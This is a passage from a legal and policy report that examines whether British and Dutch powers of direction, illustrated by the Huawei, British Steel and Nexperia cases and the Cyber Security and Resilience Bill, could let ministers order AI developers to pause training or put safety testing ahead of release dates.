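- **Does the company provide a telecommunications service?** Probably. The Act includes services that help people create, manage or store communications that a system may transmit. An assistant that drafts emails and saves old conversations seems to do all three.

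A judge might doubt that Parliament meant to make nearly every website a telecommunications operator, as this reading would. However, the government drafted the definition broadly to cover webmail, messaging apps and cloud storage. The Home Office's code of practice on interception accepts that websites and apps can be operators, but only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service.

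That limit matters for AI because a company may be an operator when it runs a chatbot, but training a model is a different activity and involves no customers' messages. A developer that trained models and sold them to other companies, but offered no service to the public, might fall outside the definition altogether. Section 94 allowed ministers to direct a network company about its other businesses, but the provisions on notices contain nothing as explicit.

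### Directions about a designated vendor

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* deals with a different problem. A telephone company may depend on equipment from a supplier that a hostile government could influence. Ministers may have no practical way to control the supplier, but they can control its customers. The Act added a procedure for this to the *Communications Act 2003*:

1. **The minister designates the supplier.** A designation notice names the company as a "designated vendor". The minister must consider this necessary for national security, and the Act lists matters to weigh, such as who owns the supplier and how secure its products are.
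2. **The minister directs the network operators.** A designated vendor direction can stop named operators from buying the vendor's products, restrict how they use them, or make them remove what they have. It must be necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim.
3. **The minister consults both sides.** The vendor can comment on the designation and on the direction, and the operators on the direction. The minister can skip this if consultation would harm national security or is not reasonably practicable.
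4. **Parliament receives copies.** The minister must lay the notice and the direction before Parliament, unless that would harm national security.
5. **Ofcom gathers evidence on compliance, and the minister enforces.** An operator that disobeys faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover, or up to £100,000 a day while the breach continues.

These directions are therefore normally published, whereas notices under the 2016 Act are secret unless the minister permits disclosure. Judicial Commissioners have no part in the procedure for directions. An operator or vendor that objects to a direction must go to court after it is issued.

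### Huawei in 2022

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's mobile and broadband networks. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with parts whose security the centre could no longer vouch for. That July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government had no legal power to compel them at the time, but operators knew that legislation was coming and began to plan for it.

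The 2021 Act supplied the legal force. On 13 October 2022, after consulting Huawei and the operators, the government designated Huawei and sent a direction to 35 operators. The main deadlines were as follows:

| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
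| 31 October 2023 | Cut Huawei's share of the access network, which connects customers, to 35 per cent |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core, which manages traffic and customers' data |
| 31 December 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely |

During the consultation, some operators warned that the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed their work, and that rushing it could cut customers off. In response, the government gave them another 11 months to clear the core of their networks.

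The minister designated Huawei but gave the orders to its customers, the telecoms operators. Huawei did not have to change its products and could still sell phones in Britain. The operators bore the direct cost of replacing equipment they had bought lawfully. In 2020 the government had estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion. Section 94 had allowed grants for such losses, but the 2021 Act has no equivalent.

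### The two test orders

None of these powers is well suited to an order about training AI models. The table assumes the minister can show a real threat to national security.

| Power | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Section 94 (now repealed) | Allowed, if the developer ran a public network | Allowed, if the developer ran a public network |
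| National security notice | Probably not allowed | Arguable |
| Technical capability notice | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Designated vendor direction | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Section 94's wording would have allowed both orders, but it applied to telecoms companies rather than AI developers. SpaceXAI, which belongs to the same group as the satellite internet provider Starlink, would perhaps have come closest to being covered, but the minister could have used the power only if the same legal entity ran the network and trained the model.

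A national security notice must specify the steps to be taken, but "put safety first" leaves the developer to choose them. The minister could try to turn that priority into a list of tests. Shutting down a named training run is easier to describe as a step, and the Act does mention emergencies. But the developer would have to be an operator in the United Kingdom, and the American companies could dispute that they are. A developer could also argue that Parliament passed the Act to govern surveillance, not to regulate research. A Judicial Commissioner might well refuse to approve the notice on that ground.

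A technical capability notice is meant to ensure that a company can comply with warrants. It could not be used to halt a model's training, because a halt would not help anyone carry out a warrant.

The 2021 Act offers only an indirect way to put pressure on an AI developer. If telephone companies used a developer's model to run their networks, the minister could designate the developer and tell the companies to stop using the model until it had passed certain tests. The developer would have no legal duty to stop training, and the pressure on it would depend on how much it sold to British networks. The US government's exclusion of the developer Anthropic also worked through customers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill borrows from the 2021 Act for other sectors.

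## British Steel: directing a private company without buying it

The last two working blast furnaces in Britain are at Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire. They make steel from iron ore and have to stay hot, because restarting a furnace that has cooled is difficult and expensive. In April 2025 their Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close them, and ministers had no legal power to stop it until Parliament passed a law, in a single day, giving them one.

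### Why Parliament met on a Saturday

Jingye bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. From 2023 it negotiated with the government over public money to replace the blast furnaces with electric furnaces, which melt scrap. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes how the talks failed. On 24 March 2025 the government offered £500 million. Jingye refused the next day, saying that it was losing £700,000 a day. British Steel then began consulting its workers about closure.

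Civil servants at first advised ministers not to intervene. On 28 March they wrote that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe". Three days later they learned that orders had been cancelled and cargoes diverted, leaving the site with only a few days' worth of raw materials above the minimum. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but talks on 9 and 10 April ended without agreement.

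On Friday 11 April the government announced that it would recall Parliament from its Easter break. Both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the next day, and it took effect at once. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) found no similar response to a crisis in an industry since 2008, when Parliament let the government nationalise the bank Northern Rock.

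The test for using the new power was the public interest, which is looser than national security. That probably helped the government, because in October 2023 its own officials had called the national security arguments for keeping the furnaces "not substantiated".

### What the Act allowed

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* covered any business that made steel, but only its assets in England. Before giving a direction, the minister had to send the company a notice that named particular assets. He had to find that the assets had gone out of use or might do so, and that it was in the public interest for their use to resume or continue. Both findings were matters for his own judgement, much as in the coal Act of 1946, but unlike that Act, this one did not require him to consult the company first. He also did not have to publish his directions or put them before Parliament.

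Once a company received a notice, it and its managers had to obey the minister's written directions. He could tell the company to sign contracts, hire staff, make payments, appoint directors or manage the business in a particular way. He could also forbid it to start insolvency proceedings.

But every direction had to serve the "continued and safe use" of the assets listed in the notice. For example, the minister could have told British Steel to idle a furnace during repairs, but not to close it permanently.

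If the company disobeyed, or the minister thought it might, he could take control of the assets. He could then do anything the company could have done to keep them in use. His powers included entering the site by force and requiring people there to help. The government could recover its expenses from the company or others in the same corporate group.

Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A parent company also committed a crime if it deliberately obstructed a direction. Managers who obeyed risked being sued by the owner for spending the company's money against its wishes, so the Act barred lawsuits against anyone for complying.

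The Act gave no one a right to compensation. Under the Act, the minister "may" pay people who lost money because of a direction, and "may" set up a compensation scheme for the steel company. The Act had no expiry date.

### Haste, breadth and the missing end date

The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that the Act's text did not change between its introduction and its passage. The government's defence was that the furnaces were running out of materials. They were indeed running out, and even on 25 April, two weeks after the government stepped in, iron ore pellets were one day from the minimum level. But the National Audit Office found that ministers had been considering emergency legislation since October 2024. They could therefore have published a draft much earlier. The government did not publish its assessment of the Act's impact until January 2026.

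The Constitution Society also objected to the breadth of the power and called the directions "disguised legislation" because Parliament does not scrutinise them. The government responded by promising MPs an update every four sitting weeks, which lets them ask questions but not block a direction.

Two Conservative peers, Lord Hunt of Wirral and Lord Davies of Gower, proposed a one-year limit in an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Marshalled List of Amendments*. The amendment would have stopped the minister from giving new notices after April 2026. But it did not clearly end directions under an existing notice, so British Steel might have remained under government control after that date.

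The government replied with a promise to repeal the Act as quickly as possible. By February 2026 the promise was weaker. In the Department for Business and Trade's *British Steel* (2026), ministers said that once they had found a solution for the site, they would end the directions and announce whether to "retain, or repeal" the Act. Lord Hunt's concern looks reasonable in hindsight, since an expiry date would have bound the government, unlike a promise of repeal.

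### Fifteen months of control

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, first instructed British Steel on 12 April to keep the furnaces going, send daily reports and let officials in. Civil servants and advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on site that evening. Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and to the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned all the shares. British Steel appointed an interim chief executive on 14 April, and raw materials reached the nearby port the next day. By 22 April the company had announced that both furnaces were secure and that it was dropping the redundancy consultation.

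The government achieved its immediate aim within ten days, and by the end of January 2026 it had issued 17 instructions. But the plant was old, and production fell short of its target almost every week.

The government also had to pay for what it ordered. On the day the Act passed, Reynolds issued a "ministerial direction", an instruction to his own civil servants to spend money that their chief official could not certify as properly justified, because there had been no time to assess whether the rescue was good value.

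The cost had reached £377 million by 31 January 2026, including £15 million for advisers. By 18 June the government had provided £555 million in working capital, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *No money spent in Wales under £2.5bn steel pledge* reported that the total had reached £751 million by 20 October, based on the department's reply to a freedom of information request.

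Before the intervention, officials had estimated that closure could lead the local economy to lose up to £802 million in output over five years, and up to 10,000 jobs. Public spending on the rescue neared that output estimate in 18 months and was still rising. This does not show that the rescue was a mistake, because public spending and lost output are different things.

### From control to ownership

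The Act gave the government control of a loss-making company but no good way to give up that control. If ministers withdrew, Jingye could close the furnaces, but if they stayed, they had to keep funding a business they did not own and could not easily rebuild or sell. Chris McDonald, a minister, told MPs that without a further law British Steel would be "trapped" in the 2025 Act (Parallel Parliament, *All 3 Chris McDonald contributions to the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill 2026-27*).

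The government introduced a nationalisation bill in May 2026, and it became law on 15 July. The state took ownership of British Steel the next day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. In September, the Public Accounts Committee found that the government still had no credible plan to make British Steel pay its way, and that the company was costing taxpayers £1.3 million a day. Around the start of December, British Steel bought the assets of a neighbouring mill, according to SteelOrbis' *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe*.

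The attempt to direct British Steel without buying it lasted 15 months. A direction works best when the owner wants to stay in business and only needs to change its conduct. Jingye wanted to stop making steel at Scunthorpe, so the government had to take over the plant's management and funding, and eventually replace Jingye as owner.

### What the courts could review

The 2025 Act did not exclude judicial review. Jingye could have asked a court whether the minister had actually made the two findings, whether they were rational, and whether each direction served the continued and safe use of the furnaces. The first two challenges would have been hard to win because Jingye had announced that it wanted to close the furnaces. The limit on purpose was stricter and would have ruled out a direction that used the steelworks for an unrelated policy.

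The Act did not mention consultation, so under the Bank Mellat ruling the minister would normally have needed a good reason for giving the company an instruction without hearing from it first. The shortage of raw materials at Scunthorpe was a good reason in April 2025, but it would have been a weaker one for an instruction issued the following winter.

A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If an Act breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, a court can at most declare the two incompatible and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

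### The right to property

The Convention protects the possessions of companies as well as people, and it distinguishes between taking property and controlling its use. Both need a basis in law and a public purpose, and must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. A state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but it may not have to pay anything if it only controls how the property is used. Even then, a heavy loss without compensation can upset the fair balance.

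Jingye kept its shares, so the 2025 directions formally controlled only the use of its property. Jingye could have argued that a shareholder locked out of the site and the accounts has lost nearly everything that makes ownership useful. The government's best answer would have been that the arrangement was temporary and that the business was already losing money when officials arrived.

Nationalisation removed any doubt that the state had taken the property, and the dispute moved to its value. A minister told MPs that an independent valuer would decide on compensation and that it "could be nil", according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*. The valuer must take account of the site's environmental and safety liabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. British Steel also owes the rescue money to the Crown, which might reduce the value further.

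Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing for their shares after 2008, because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in 2012. That precedent helps the government, though Jingye can argue that British Steel had not yet asked for a rescue of that kind when officials took over.

### Investment treaties

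In an investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, usually by paying compensation if they take an investor's property. Many treaties let the investor bring a claim before international arbitrators instead of the host country's courts. The arbitrators can order a state to pay even if its parliament authorised the takeover.

Jingye had begun formal consultations under the treaty between Britain and China by June 2026, a month before it lost its shares, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that in July the company demanded full compensation for its losses, called Britain's offer "virtually zero" and said it would never compromise.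 Jingye repeated the demand in August.

A treaty claim could make the takeover more expensive, but it would not return the furnaces to Jingye. An American AI developer would be in a weaker position, because Britain and the United States have no such treaty. It might have a claim if it held its British business through a subsidiary in a country that has one with Britain. Otherwise it would have to rely on the British courts, the Convention and pressure from Washington.

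### Blast furnaces and model weights

Everything the government needed to make steel was at Scunthorpe or could be delivered there, so it could shut Jingye out and run the plant without help from China. Officials on site could also see whether the furnaces were lit.

A developer's most valuable asset may be the files containing its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The developer can copy these files to a computer abroad, perhaps within hours. Officials who then seized the original machines would have the hardware and one copy of the weights. Much of a developer's remaining value is the knowledge of its researchers, who can resign and join a company in another country. The steel Act let a minister order a company to hire people, but such an order could not make skilled researchers want to stay.

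An AI Act based on the steel Act would therefore need a different purpose, because the steel Act existed to keep assets in use, whereas the specific test order takes them out of use. It would also need to let the minister halt training after finding, for example, that a named model poses a serious danger.

The Act would also have to cover the companies that own the computers, because many developers rent them. A data centre's owner could suspend a customer's account or keep records of what ran on its machines. The records would matter because an inspector could see that the machines were running but not which model they were training.

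The steel Act let the minister stop a company from disposing of its assets. For AI, the ban would have to cover copying model weights, since a developer that sends a copy abroad still has the original. It would also have to apply from the moment the company received the notice.

Parliament could not safely wait for an emergency and then pass the Act in a day. The government announced the steel bill on a Friday and had its powers on the Saturday. The day's warning did no harm at Scunthorpe because nobody could move a blast furnace overnight, but an AI developer with the same warning could have copied its model weights abroad before MPs met.

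Creating the power in advance carries the risks that Lord Hunt raised, but Parliament could reduce them by making each order lapse after 90 days unless both Houses renewed it. A time limit should be easier to set than it was for steel, because a pause for testing has an obvious end, while a steelworks that loses money needs support indefinitely. A pause also costs the government much less than keeping a plant running, though the developer might seek compensation for the computers it could not use.

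These gaps matter most if the developer is determined to get round the law. A company with British offices, staff and customers has good reasons to obey, and its directors would not want to risk prison over a 90-day delay.

### The two test orders

The 2025 Act applies only to steelmakers, so it would allow neither test order. Suppose Parliament passed an AI Act with the changes above. One developer trains its models in a British data centre, and another has customers in Britain but no staff or computers there.

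| Developer | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in a British data centre | Allowed, but hard to enforce if the managers are abroad | Allowed, and enforceable at the data centre |
| Has only British customers | Enforceable only through sales in Britain | Enforceable only through sales in Britain |

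For the first developer, the specific test order is easier to enforce. Officials could enter the data centre and switch off the training run. If a copy of the half-trained model was already abroad, the developer could resume training there, but only if it found enough spare chips. Large training runs need so many chips that this might take weeks or months, so the order could still achieve much of the intended delay.

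The general test order depends on the people who set release dates. If they work in London, the minister could direct them personally and prosecute them for disobeying. If they work in California, he could appoint new directors to the British subsidiary, but those directors would have no say over the parent company's plans. Good testing also takes skill and effort, which a resentful workforce may not supply.

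The minister could do little against the second developer except restrict its sales. Parliament could make it a crime for a foreign company to continue a training run abroad, but American courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties. A Dutch minister faced a milder version of this problem in 2025, when he gave an order to a chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands and a large factory in China.

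## Nexperia: a Dutch minister's order to a chipmaker

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars, consumer electronics and telecoms equipment. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law written for wartime to give himself a veto over some of the company's decisions. Nexperia continued to manage its own operations. Four days later China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and some carmakers ran short of chips.

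### The Goods Availability Act

The Act filled a gap in Dutch preparations for war. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van Toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government could already demand information, stockpiles and some preparatory work from companies. If it wanted more, it had to either requisition goods, which was expensive and left officials to store and look after them, or wait and risk finding them gone when it needed them. The new law let a minister leave the goods with their owner and forbid the owner to change them.

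Any minister can use the power with the economics minister's agreement. The Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the Act as first published, requires the minister to judge an order necessary to keep goods available in a war, a threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances. He can order whoever holds the goods to:

- make no changes to the goods, their location or their use without his written permission
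- make changes that he specifies
- not use up or process the goods without his permission
- maintain the goods properly.

In 1952, for example, a minister could have told a merchant to keep copper in its Rotterdam warehouse. The merchant would still have owned the copper. According to the memorandum, a minister cannot order anyone to use up or process goods, so he could not have made a factory turn the copper into wire. The British steel Act went further by letting a minister order a company to keep producing.

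Under the 1952 text, deliberate disobedience was punishable by up to two years in prison. The minister could also undo a forbidden change at the offender's expense. Unlike the steel Act, the 1952 Act required the state to compensate holders of goods for losses that an order caused them.

The government expected the Act to last only a short time in its original form, but it was still in force more than 70 years later. The encyclopedia article *Goods Availability Act* describes the Nexperia order as the Act's first use.

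### What the minister ordered, and why

Nexperia had been holding voluntary talks with the ministry about economic security since late 2023. Karremans wrote to parliament on 14 October that he had intervened because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Zhang was also the founder of Wingtech.

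Karremans gave more detail in a second letter on 19 November, published as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips and package them. The minister said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough knowledge and equipment had moved. He called Nexperia the last producer of such chips with capacity in Europe.

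Zhang's lawyers described him in court as a businessman leading Nexperia through a difficult geopolitical period. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that one of them disclosed that the company had explored selling its European factories to reduce the risk of a US blacklisting. Other executives had not known about the plan.

The order let the minister block, for up to a year, any decision that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. Ordinary production and exports were to continue. On the same day, the minister appointed officials from his ministry's economic security department to check compliance (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025).

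The minister did not announce the order at first because the matter was commercially sensitive. Others made it public on 12 October, and he issued a statement the same day.

### The separate case in the Enterprise Chamber

The Enterprise Chamber, not the minister's order, removed Zhang. The chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that specialises in company law. Several Nexperia directors applied to it on 1 October, the day after the order.

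The Chamber suspended Zhang as a director, appointed a non-executive director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. It provisionally found good reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly. The directors had accused Zhang of conflicts of interest, endangering the group's finances and trying to dismiss staff and fellow directors improperly. Wingtech's holding company kept the remaining share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and see company information, according to the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak.

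| | Minister's order | Enterprise Chamber case |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The economics minister | Directors of Nexperia |
| Whose interest it serves | The public's | The company's |
| What it did | Gave the minister a veto | Suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an administrator |
| Later history | The minister suspended it in November 2025 | The measures stayed in place, and the court added more in November 2026 |

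Karremans told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Zhang's conduct had prompted both procedures but that they were legally separate. The state still joined the court case to explain its order and the public interests at stake. Wingtech objected to the state's role and complained that the court issued its first rulings in a single day, without giving it a chance to argue its side. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, Just Auto reported.

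In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place and ordered a formal investigation. The Chamber found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care and had stopped following agreements with the ministry, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. These findings give the minister's account of the facts some independent support, but they do not settle whether his order was lawful, because the Chamber said the order had played no role in its decision.

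### China's export ban

China's measure of 4 October required a licence for shipments to customers from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from one plant, in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Uncertainty about the licences and long waits for them left customers short of chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz and other companies looked for new suppliers.

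On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement for exports to resume. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. He said China now appeared to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the talks and that Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the earlier conduct. The court's measures also reassured him. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. Because of its one-year limit, the order had presumably expired by the end of September 2026.

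China responded within four days of the order, which lasted seven weeks. Although the Dutch government could block company decisions in Nijmegen, China could stop most of the company's finished chips from reaching customers. A minister who directs a foreign-owned AI developer would face a similar risk if the owner's home country supplied something the minister's economy needed. The United States, for example, could restrict the chips or cloud services that Dutch businesses buy from American companies.

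### A company in two parts

Nexperia remained divided after the suspension of the order. Its Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit blamed each other for disrupting production. Headquarters said the unit had ignored its instructions, and the unit said headquarters had stopped sending it wafers. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that in December 2025 the Chinese unit told customers it could operate independently throughout 2026. By September it had largely rebuilt its own supply chain. The rest of the company was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and in July its interim chief executive expected the worst shortages to be over by the end of the year, according to IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026).

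The dispute also spread to courts in both countries:

- In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.
- Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in damages from Nexperia and others, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).
- Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese unit in the Netherlands for about $2 billion, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

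On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia ask investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, which it called "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its holding.

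Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The fines may still matter to Wingtech because it owns a valuable company in the Netherlands.

### Was the intervention justified?

Karremans argued that Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe if he had not acted. He rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken control of the company, and compared the state's role to a supervisor's. He also said he had acted without instructions from any other country.

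The minister wanted to preserve a balance in which Europe needed the Asian factories and they needed European wafers. That balance is weaker now that the Chinese unit has found wafers elsewhere. The court's measures and the conduct of both halves of the company also contributed to this, and no one can know what Zhang would have done without the order. But the intervention clearly failed to keep the supply chain together.

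In February 2026 Chinese government spokesman Lin Jian called improper Dutch administrative interference the root of the problem, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*. Wingtech threatened to claim as much as $8 billion from the Dutch state, possibly through international arbitration. The 1952 Act's compensation rules may not help Wingtech much, because they protect whoever holds the goods. Wingtech owns shares in Nexperia, which holds the factories and patents.

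Dutch MPs also raised legal objections. One asked in the Tweede Kamer what emergency had justified using the Act, since the Netherlands was not at war. The government's first public statement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), said the aim was to prevent Nexperia's products from becoming unavailable in an emergency. The Act's wording gives some support to using it before an emergency begins, because a minister can hardly secure goods for a war if he has to wait until it starts. However, the Act would then cover almost any important factory in peacetime.

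The breadth of the veto is harder to defend. The Act concerns changes to goods, which plainly includes moving a machine to China but does not include dismissing a manager or taking out a loan, even if doing so endangers the company's continuity. In his November letter, Karremans described the order more narrowly, as putting changes to the means of production under his supervision.

In the Tweede Kamer, a Volt MP accepted that the minister had needed to intervene, but compared him to a driver who accelerated without updating his navigation system. The MP also asked whether the order would have been enough without the court, which is unclear because the court acted within a day.

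### Control by veto

A veto is much cheaper than the control the British government took at Scunthorpe. Karremans did not have to buy raw materials, pay wages or find new managers, and people who understood chips kept making most of the decisions. Governments sometimes hold similar vetoes through special shares, but Karremans did not need to own any.

A veto has two weaknesses. The minister can block a decision only if he knows about it, and managers who want to move assets have a strong incentive not to tell him. A veto also cannot compel anyone to act. When deliveries from Dongguan stopped, Karremans could not have restarted them by blocking a decision.

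### Could "goods" include an AI model?

The 1952 Act probably covers an AI model's weights. It defines goods as all things, "tangible as well as intangible", and according to the memorandum, the drafters included intangible things to give the law the widest possible scope. Karremans also used the Act to protect intellectual property. Weights seem to fit the definition because a developer normally has legal rights in them.

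Access to a model is a harder case. Suppose Dutch hospitals rely on an assistant that an American developer runs in California. A hospital's contract might count as an intangible good, but the order would go to the hospital, as holder of the contract, and would not keep the assistant running. The minister could instead order the developer not to change how its model is used. The Act allows orders that must be carried out abroad, but the memorandum describes this power as meant for goods at sea or in foreign ports, to be used with the local government's help if necessary. The minister would need the US government's help to enforce an order against the developer.

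The Act would suit an order stopping a Dutch developer from moving its model to a foreign parent company. But a court would have to decide whether sending a copy of the weights abroad counts as a change to the goods.

Neither of the test orders fits the Act well:

- **The general test order** would probably fail. The Act does allow "general" orders, but this means orders published for everyone who holds certain goods. It does not let a minister set a company's priorities, and putting safety testing ahead of release dates is not an instruction about the condition, place or use of a particular good.
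- **The specific test order** comes closer. Training a model changes its weights, and a minister can forbid changes to a good without his permission. But the order must be necessary to keep the good available in a war or similar emergency. A minister who halts training because a model might be dangerous has a different aim, so a court would probably strike the order down.

Parliament could write a veto for AI that avoided this problem. Developers would have to notify the minister before starting a large training run or releasing a model, and he could block either on safety grounds. He could carry out the specific test order by withholding permission for 90 days, and achieve much of the general test order's purpose by refusing each release until the developer had finished its tests. As in Britain, the power would matter only to developers with a substantial presence in the country.

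## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and AI developers

British ministers are asking Parliament to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would let a minister give orders to companies that run essential services and to some of their suppliers. This new power is designed for computer networks, unlike the law the Dutch minister had to apply to a chipmaker, which was written for wartime stockpiles. The Bill does not cover AI developers as a group, but it could cover a developer that runs a data centre, sells cloud computing or supplies an essential service.

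The government introduced the Bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and a Lords committee examined it in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs debated it again on 24 November, after the Lords had amended it. It had not become law at the start of December, when IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

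### Orders to regulated companies

The Bill builds on the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require certain companies to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The Regulations cover drinking water, transport, energy, health, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The Bill adds data centres and medium and large firms that manage other organisations' IT.

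The UK government wants a power of direction to fill a gap in the law. In February 2024 the United States said that Chinese state hackers had placed themselves inside American water, energy and transport networks, ready to disrupt them later. The government's *Power to direct regulated entities* explains that if the same thing happened in the UK, ministers could not order the affected companies to deal with it.

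The new power is in clause 43 of the Bill as introduced, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*. Later amendments may change the numbering. Before giving a direction, the minister must consider that:

- a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security
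- the direction is necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

The first condition matters most for AI. Another part of the Bill defines a compromise broadly, to include unauthorised access and anything that undermines a system's confidentiality, availability or operation, and defines a relevant system as one that an essential activity, or a supply vital to that activity, relies on. A power station's control network would count as a relevant system, but the condition would not cover dangers unrelated to such systems, such as a chatbot that gives effective advice on making poisons.

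For the second condition, the government expects the minister to consider whether another measure would achieve the same result and what the order would cost the economy. Courts ask both questions, among others, when they test proportionality.

A direction must specify what the company has to do or stop doing, and by when. The government gives the example of hackers who hide in an essential service's network by using its own legitimate software. The minister could order the company to check whether they are there and, if so, to remove them.

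The minister must consult the company before issuing a direction, unless doing so would be contrary to national security. A company that objects can seek judicial review of the direction or of any penalty.

### Secrecy

The minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, except for reasons of national security or where publication would unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. The minister can also forbid a company to disclose information about a direction, with a penalty of up to £10 million, or £50,000 a day, for doing so.

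MPs disagreed about how much Parliament could examine under these exceptions. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise a direction that the government had redacted for national security, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, after MPs had received a letter, Spencer raised the answer again in a point of order (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

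His question matters because nearly every direction under clause 43 would concern national security, so the exception could cover most uses of the power. Unlike the surveillance notices that replaced section 94 of the Telecommunications Act, a direction does not need a judge's approval in advance. If Parliament does not see a direction either, the only outside check may be a court case brought by the company.

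### Penalties

If the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is disobeying a direction, the minister first sends it a formal notification. The company can respond, and the minister may then order it to comply at once and impose a penalty. The minister can also require a regulator to gather evidence about compliance, and the regulator may inspect the company's premises to do so.

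The maximum penalty for a business is £17 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a continuing breach, the maximum is £100,000 a day.

The effect on an AI developer would depend on whose turnover counts. If a developer's British subsidiary earns £200 million a year and the whole group earns £40 billion, ten per cent of turnover is £20 million for the subsidiary, which the group could easily pay, or £4 billion for the group. The government plans regulations that would, by default, count only the turnover of the company that received the direction, and would set out when to include the rest of the group.

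The daily penalty would matter less. A developer that ignored a 90-day halt to training would owe at most £9 million in daily penalties, and one in a close race with its rivals might decide that continuing to train was worth the money.

After the Bill becomes law, ministers will have the power only once they have made regulations to bring it into force and define turnover.

### Orders to regulators

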